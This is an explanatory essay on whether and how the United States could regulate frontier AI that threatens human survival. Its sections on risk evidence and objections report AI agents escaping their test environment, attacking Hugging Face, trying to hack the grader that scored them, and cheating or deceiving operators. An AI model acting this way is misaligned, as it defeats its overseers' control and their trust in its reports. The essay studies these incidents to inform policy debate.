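# Should AI that threatens human survival be regulated, and can the United States do it against industry influence?

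## What would it mean to regulate AI that threatens human survival?

Some AI researchers, lawmakers and company leaders believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life or permanently take control of the future away from people. Regulating such AI means putting legal duties on the small group of companies that develop the most capable systems, to make those outcomes less likely. The duties under discussion range from publishing a safety plan to stopping work altogether. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no binding safety law for these systems. California, New York and Illinois had their own laws, and the leading companies had made promises to the White House.

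Some people in the AI industry share this worry. In May 2023, executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed an open letter stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, a 2024 article in the congressional newspaper Roll Call.

### Existential risk and ordinary harm

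An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to direct its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they reach and how badly they harm each person. He called a danger existential only if it was both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global, but the survivors could rebuild, so Bostrom classed it as endurable. People learned to manage epidemics, car crashes and reactor accidents by trial and error, but he argued that this method fails when humanity could not recover from the first mistake.

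Most harm from AI is endurable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped prepare, lists scams, blackmail, fake intimate images, fabricated answers and some signs of falling demand for young workers in jobs such as writing. A legislature can measure these harms and correct its rules as it goes, but it has to act on forecasts to prevent extinction.

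One of the two main routes to a catastrophe on that scale is misuse, in which a person or a state deliberately uses AI to do something terrible. The usual example is an engineered pathogen. Bostrom raised this fear without reference to AI, pointing to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. AI may supply know-how that an attacker lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later expert consensus that AI's progress at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise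 an attacker needs. Even a very deadly engineered pandemic might leave survivors who could rebuild, so much of what people fear from misuse would be catastrophic but not existential.

The other route is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This can happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom imagined a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. In a laboratory experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call a system with such a goal "misaligned".

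According to Bengio and colleagues, people could lose control of an AI system only if it is able to undermine human oversight, has a tendency to do so, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. In their survey, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause such a loss of control. But they used evidence from before December 2025, and they also found that the length of task AI agents could handle alone had been doubling about every seven months, so their judgment may soon be out of date.

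Misuse and misalignment call for somewhat different rules. A company can reduce misuse by controlling who gets access to a model and what the model will help them do. A misaligned system could do damage inside the company that built it before any customer uses it, and a rule that takes effect only on release would not cover this.

### Frontier models and the firms that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many tasks, such as writing software and answering scientific questions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits the number of developers. The research group Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the best-resourced.

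A law needs a more precise criterion than "most capable", and legislators have mostly used computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, ten times lower.

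The great advantage of computing power as a test is that a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. But it is a poor measure of danger, because it can cover models that are not dangerous and miss some that are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European line by the end of 2028, which is no longer a small class. Better training methods also let capable models stay below the line. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported SB 53, which sets a higher line than Europe's, and since June 2026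 it has recommended 10^25.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure is about a hundred times below the level of leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first point, at least for Anthropic's models. The second is a fair concern, but a revenue test like California's would partly address it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would drop the emphasis on computing power, which they call arbitrary, and write rules around cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Their approach is closer to what people fear, but somebody would have to test a model before anyone knew which rules applied to it.

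### Forms of regulation, from lightest to heaviest

| Form | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep promises of its own choosing, with no legal penalty for breaking them. |
| Disclosure | Publish how it assesses and limits the worst risks, and do so truthfully. |
| Incident reporting | Tell a public authority, by a deadline, when something has gone dangerously wrong. |
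| Liability under a duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, or answer for the failure in court. |
| Mandatory outside testing | Let independent examiners inspect its models and its safety practices. |
| Pre-approval (licensing) | Get a public authority's permission before training or releasing a model. |
| Pause or ban | Stop training or releasing models beyond a stated limit, for a time or for good. |

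The White House accord of 29 September 2026 belongs in the top row. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's findings, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that dropped its auditor would break no law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, accordingly described the arrangement as self-regulation.

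SB 53 covers the next two rows. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. It violates the law if it makes materially false statements about the framework or its compliance with it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally, which partly covers danger that arises before release. Brookings, the Washington research institute, sees the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

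The California statute also shows how much legal terms differ from philosophical ones. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Fifty people are less than a hundred-millionth of humanity. The low threshold still makes sense, because a disaster of that size could be the only warning before a larger one.

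IBM argued in 2024 that liability should replace licensing and federal oversight, with courts holding developers and users responsible for the harm they cause. This is a serious alternative for ordinary harm, and it spares the government from judging models in advance. But after human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A duty of care can still change a company's behavior through lawsuits over smaller harms, or through a regulator with power to enforce the duty before anyone is hurt. A Senate draft of September 2026 combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

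With outside testing, someone other than the company judges whether its AI is safe, though the company may still decide whether to release it. A June 2026 draft House bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Under pre-approval, the government decides whether a model can be released. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a system in 2023, with a federal agency that would register developers, audit their models and issue licenses. Beier and MacCarthy want licenses to rest on independent audits, and they would treat an audit as approved if the government has not acted within a set time, as in American merger review. Under that rule an overworked agency would let models through, but if approval required the agency to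 act, its delays would hold models back whether or not they were dangerous.

A pause could be total or conditional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and that each laboratory cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. One measure of capability would be pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that this measure ignores the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The limits would be voluntary. A statute could impose similar ones, but legislators would face the same problem of deciding what to measure.

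### How American government makes such rules

A federal duty normally starts as a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. The chamber refers it to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills die there. In 2024, after months of briefings on AI, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer released a policy road map that left the committees to write the legislation. Roll Call found at the time that none of the proposals to supervise advanced AI was moving quickly.

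A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, senators can prolong debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes. The Senate also passes many measures quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can stop this by objecting. Sponsors therefore often try to attach a proposal to a larger bill that Congress is bound to pass. In 2024, for example, Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs tried to use the annual defense bill to require that a human take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

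Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, which the president can sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers in January 2027 under a Republican president, Donald Trump, so a safety bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override a veto.

Statutes seldom settle technical details. Congress usually assigns a task to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. The agency has only the powers that Congress has granted it, and a president cannot create a licensing system by executive order unless a statute supports it. Companies can challenge the rule in court, where a judge may find that the agency exceeded the statute or that the statute violates the Constitution. Each stage also gives the industry a chance to shape the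 rule in its own favor, which scholars call regulatory capture.

States can pass their own safety laws, but the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can therefore displace state law, a power called preemption. The House draft of June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws that Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes as "targeting the development of AI models". Under a federal floor, Congress would instead set a minimum and states could go further. Beier and MacCarthy's proposal falls between the two. Federal law alone would govern the dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks, while states would keep their powers over consumer protection, privacy and lawsuits for harm. Preemption extends protection to the whole country if the federal standard is strong, but if the standard is weak, its main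 effect is to cancel existing state laws.

### Whether the law should act, and whether it can

Whether the law should restrict AI that threatens human survival depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, what would be lost by restricting it, and whether developers would be careful enough without a law. The United States' ability to restrict it depends on votes, expertise, court rulings and money. People often confuse these questions, usually by treating a bill's failure as proof that it was a bad idea.

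Whether AI is dangerous enough to regulate does not depend on how quickly Congress can pass a law. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, treated these as separate questions in 2024. He wanted federal limits on AI that could have existential consequences, and had joined three colleagues in proposing federal oversight of frontier models, but he called the plan unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with him about the danger. Montgomery did not think that AI posed an existential risk, and saw no need for licenses.

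If American institutions turn out to be unable to regulate frontier AI, that would show a limit of the institutions, not that AI should go unregulated. The limit need not be permanent, since an election or an accident could change political support for regulation. Unlike people who think the law should leave AI alone, those who think it should act but that Congress can't have reason to look to the states or try to change how Congress works.

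Whether to regulate and whether the United States can do it are questions that overlap in one place, the decision to support or oppose a particular bill. If the only bill that could pass combined a weak federal standard with broad preemption of state law, a person who favors strict regulation could reasonably oppose it. They could think the bill was worse than the laws it would replace and still consider the risk just as serious.

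## Why should the law restrict such AI instead of leaving safety to its developers?

A company that makes something dangerous usually has its own reasons to be careful, because accidents cost it money, customers and staff. Supporters of a law have to explain why those reasons are too weak when an accident could kill everyone. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some AI that companies are building, or soon will build, has a non-negligible chance of killing everyone.
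2. The developers would bear only a sliver of that loss.
3. Competition punishes a firm that slows down alone.
4. Nobody could compensate the victims, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.
5. Therefore the law should bind developers before the harm happens.

### How likely is it that AI will kill everyone?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate to calculate from, and every published estimate of the risk that AI will cause extinction is a judgment. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

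The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their answers varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

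The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question from a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and were asked before it began. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. Many of the models cited surveys or experts in their explanations, so their agreement probably reflects human writing and adds little evidence.

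Some critics reject this kind of survey altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Extinction was evidently not the main worry of most researchers in 2024, but we can't infer from this how likely they thought it was. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry more about misinformation, which was already spreading.

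Forecasting panels try to do better by recruiting people with good records of prediction as well as AI experts, and by asking about precise outcomes. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Kauk notes that experts and proven forecasters have differed about tenfold on such questions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a new panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the median expert's answer depended strongly on how fast AI improves:

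| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are for the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction would be less likely. But the panel answered before September 2026, when an OpenAI model proved a result on one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the rapid scenario probably deserves more weight now.

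People who work on AI have given higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*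 (2026).

Averaging these numbers makes no sense because they are answers to different questions. They also come from people who chose to speak up, several of whom went into safety research because they were worried. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. Insiders may be wrong, but they have seen systems that outsiders have not, and people paid to build a product don't usually market it by warning about it.

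The behavior of AI models also provides some evidence for legal restrictions. According to Axios, in August 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In a May opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI counted 44 documented incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving their operators.

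The escape is relevant to all three conditions for loss of control (ability, tendency and opportunity), since the agents got past a barrier their own developer had set up. But OpenAI could still halt the work afterwards, and an agent that breaks rules to finish a task may not be inclined to resist people permanently. The incidents make the danger more credible and a zero chance of extinction hard to defend, but they don't show whether that chance is 1% or 10%.

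### What a developer stands to lose

Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion is developing an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The company's owners would lose its full value if that happened, so their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $34 trillion.

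| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to the owners | Expected loss to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $34 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $340 billion |

The public's loss is 3,400 times the owners' loss in every row of the table, so people who disagree about the odds can still agree that a developer has far too little money at stake. The table also understates the public's loss, because it leaves out everyone outside the United States.

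Economists derive the $10 million figure from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values their life at $10 million. At that rate, a 1% risk comes to $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year and more than people could actually pay, so the $34 trillion is best read as an order of magnitude.

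AI developers would die too, which gives them a stronger reason for care than the makers of tobacco or asbestos had. But each executive can lose only their own life. If a founder values that life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $100 million. They might accept that for a good chance of making $50 billion. Most of the people at risk have no chance of such a profit, although they would share in whatever benefits AI brings, and the case against restriction starts from those benefits.

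The usual way to make a company care about harming people is to let those people sue. If a developer had to pay for all the damage it caused, it would have a financial reason to prevent that damage. This fails when the damage is more than the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full the amount for which a court finds it liable.

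To see how this weakens the incentive, let a company spend an amount x on care, and let p(x) be the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If the accident does harm h and the company has assets A, the company wants to minimize:

x + p(x) × (h or A, whichever is smaller)

Society wants to minimize the sum of what a company spends on safety and the expected harm from a disaster. But a company can lose no more than its assets, so it treats any disaster that would do more harm than that as if the harm only equaled its assets. As a result, it spends too little on safety. Shavell (2005) adds that such a company will also engage in the dangerous activity too often.

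For example, if $20 billion of precautions would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, they would save the public $50 billion on average and be well worth buying. But a company with $1 trillion in assets could pay no more than that in damages, so the precautions would save it only $5 billion on average. On purely financial grounds, it would not buy them.

Compulsory insurance can help with smaller accidents, since insurers have reason to inspect their clients when their own money is at risk. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of, and the $10 trillion disaster in the example is 500 times that size. A law could require developers to hold enough assets to pay, but a requirement anywhere near $10 trillion would in practice be a ban. Extinction would leave no court to hear a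 lawsuit, so the threat of one adds nothing to what the owners already stand to lose.

### Whether a firm can slow down alone

Even if a developer cares about the public, a less careful rival may build such AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures "enmity" and ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as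 much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which comes to ε/n because each team wins one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

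s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes out above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise safety falls as rivals multiply or grow more hostile. Setting μ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

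A law that only required firms to publish how capable their models are could make a race worse, because a leading firm has more reason to cut corners when it can see a rival close behind.

In the model, a team that slows down alone also loses most of its chance of winning and makes disaster only slightly less likely. If two teams with enmity 1 are each at half safety, and one moves to complete safety while the other doesn't change, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the careless team now usually wins. If a law holds both to complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then twice what it was when both were at half safety. A selfish company could therefore want a law that binds it, provided the law also binds its rival.

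Several AI firms can make money at once, and customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. So the assumptions behind this argument, that the winner takes everything and that safety only slows a team down, are not quite true of the AI business. Companies also sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents escaped. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public and gave it to about 50 vetted partners, though The Washington Times' piece points out that no law required this. Companies can therefore pause some work or delay a product despite competition, but giving up the lead for a year or more would be much harder.

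People inside the companies describe pressure much like that in the model. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, which is less than asking for a law. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said, according to Common Dreams, that developers who believe their technology could cause extinction keep building it because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise win.

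The employees were thinking mainly of recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors. It makes being first more valuable, because a small lead could grow quickly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyzes the choice to begin this process when another party faces the same choice, and argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

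An American law would bind American developers, but the model gives little reason to expect safety if a hostile team stays outside the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in effect claiming that enmity is close to 1 when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". This gap in the argument matters more for a long pause than for rules that delay developers only slightly.

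### When nobody can learn from the mistake

Lawmakers cannot correct their rules after an extinction, but they can learn from smaller accidents beforehand. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened. They may be right, but only if a smaller accident comes first and has the same cause as the larger one.

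In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that cost-benefit analysis applies even to disasters that must never happen once, and that by this standard governments spend too little on preventing them. One of his methods divides the most a government would spend to remove a risk by the size of the loss, which gives the probability that would justify that limit. A government that would spend at most $1 billion a year to avert a loss of $3,400 trillion is acting as if the yearly risk were about one in 3.4 million. Hardly anyone who has studied AI risk would confidently defend an estimate that low.

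Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, is a known critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should block an activity until someone proves it safe. Sunstein objects that restrictions create risks too, so a strict version of the principle forbids every option, including regulation. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. Where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign a reliable probability to it, a government may reasonably accept extra burdens to rule it out, as long as those burdens are not themselves extreme. Some sacrifice to keep options open is also worthwhile when the harm is irreversible. This reasoning fits AI fairly well, and it would support modest safety rules more easily than a permanent ban.

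The economist Martin Weitzman went further in a 2009 paper on climate change. He studied "fat-tailed" risks, for which the probability of very bad outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a chance of 1 in 100, a loss of $2 trillion a chance of 1 in 200, a loss of $4 trillion a chance of 1 in 400, and so on. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so if there is no largest possible loss, the total is infinite. Weitzman showed that a standard economic model can produce a similar result when people have little data about a possible catastrophe, and that society should then be willing to pay an unlimited amount for protection.

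William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, above all that people's suffering grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Such people would give up almost everything to avoid even a minute risk of extinction, which real people don't do. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, willingness to pay is finite, and a risk without a fat tail may justify just as much spending as one with a fat tail. I think the critics have the stronger argument in the case of AI, because anyone who values each life at $10 million has already put a limit on the loss, however large. They don't refute the more modest point that the expected loss depends on the mean of the plausible probabilities rather than the median. In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

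Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied ordinary economics to AI directly. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In Jones's model, people choose how much income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of income they should spend on safety, then:

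s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

That is Jones's rough lower estimate. The full model assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which still leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion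 a year.

In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.5% justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, while a risk of 0.1% justifies spending nothing. A large expected loss therefore does not justify a safety measure unless the measure also works at a reasonable price. Nobody has good data on how well money or law reduces AI risk, and Jones's figures for this are assumptions.

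Jones's main calculation gives no value to future generations. If people care about them even modestly, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should not rely on concern for future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes. This is politically useful because voters need not care about people in the distant future to want protection from AI.

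A government could pay for safety research without restricting anyone. But Jones also observes that AI laboratories impose huge costs and benefits on others, so leaving them alone is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether to tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### The argument from consent

Even if the benefits of a risky AI system outweighed its dangers for almost everyone, some people would still object that nobody asked them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The complaint is partly about who decides to take the risk. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 1% risk of death needs the patient's agreement, even if the operation is a good idea. A few AI companies may be exposing the whole population to a risk of that size, and people cannot avoid it by refusing to use their products.

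Taken literally, though, this argument would also rule out driving, power stations and airlines, which all put strangers at some risk. A society in which each person could veto every risk would come to a halt. We accept the risk from other people's driving because we mostly drive or ride ourselves, because the risk to each of us is small, and because elected governments set speed limits and license drivers. This gives people some say over the risk, even though they haven't individually consented to it.

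So the argument is stronger as a demand for public authorization. If Congress examined the danger and passed a law allowing development to continue under certain conditions, the objection would be much weaker, at least for Americans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so requiring public consent would not obviously lead to a ban. People in other countries would share the danger but have no vote in Congress, which is a reason for an international agreement as well as a national law.

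A legislature can fail to act for many reasons that have nothing to do with approving of a risk, so I'm not convinced that Congress has consented to this one by doing nothing.

### How much law the argument supports

If the argument works, it supports a rule that applies before any harm occurs, because lawsuits come too late. It also supports binding all the leading developers, because a developer will find it hard to keep a promise when a rival gains by breaking the same one. The White House accord improves on separate promises by covering several rivals at once, but it is not binding.

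The argument does not determine which rule to choose. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might want outside testing and incident reports, which cost little, but reject a pause. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk exceeds 10% within a decade could reasonably accept a very expensive pause, if it would work. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but slowing it would need very different laws from stopping it. Licensing also wouldn't protect anyone if the agency issuing the licenses couldn't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

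## What are the strongest arguments against restricting it by law?

Some critics of AI safety laws want no new law at all. Others would accept rules lighter than licensing or a pause, or laws aimed at something other than training and releasing models. Their best objections concern the evidence of danger, the harm from delay, China, the laws already in force and the abuse of government power.

### Is the evidence of extinction risk too thin?

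The fullest case against restricting AI by law is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution. They call it "normal" because they expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did, and believe people can keep control of it by ordinary means.

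Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either past cases to count, as an insurer has with car accidents, or a known system to calculate from, as a poker player has with a deck of cards. They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI have neither. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defenses easily meets this standard, but requiring a license to develop a model may not.

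Opponents of legal restrictions also have reason to think the risk is low, because organizations try a system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them or broke traffic laws, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Events in 2026 count against this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Nobody had trusted them with an important job. Anthropic also disclosed an escape during security testing, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). But the damage at Hugging Face was small, and OpenAI paused afterwards, roughly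 as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an organization to do.

Narayanan now states the thesis more cautiously. In September 2025, AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, applied the thesis even to AI that improves itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, though this did not worry him much. Two months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. AI that speeds up research is not yet a sharp break with the past, but the exception Narayanan allowed for has become less remote. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

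Thin evidence of danger is not evidence of safety, because if it can't justify a 10% estimate of the risk, it can't justify 0.01% either. Irving (2026) warns in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers may come too late to use. The principle about freedom can also support restriction, since reasonable people can reject the belief that frontier development is safe, and they bear the risk anyway.

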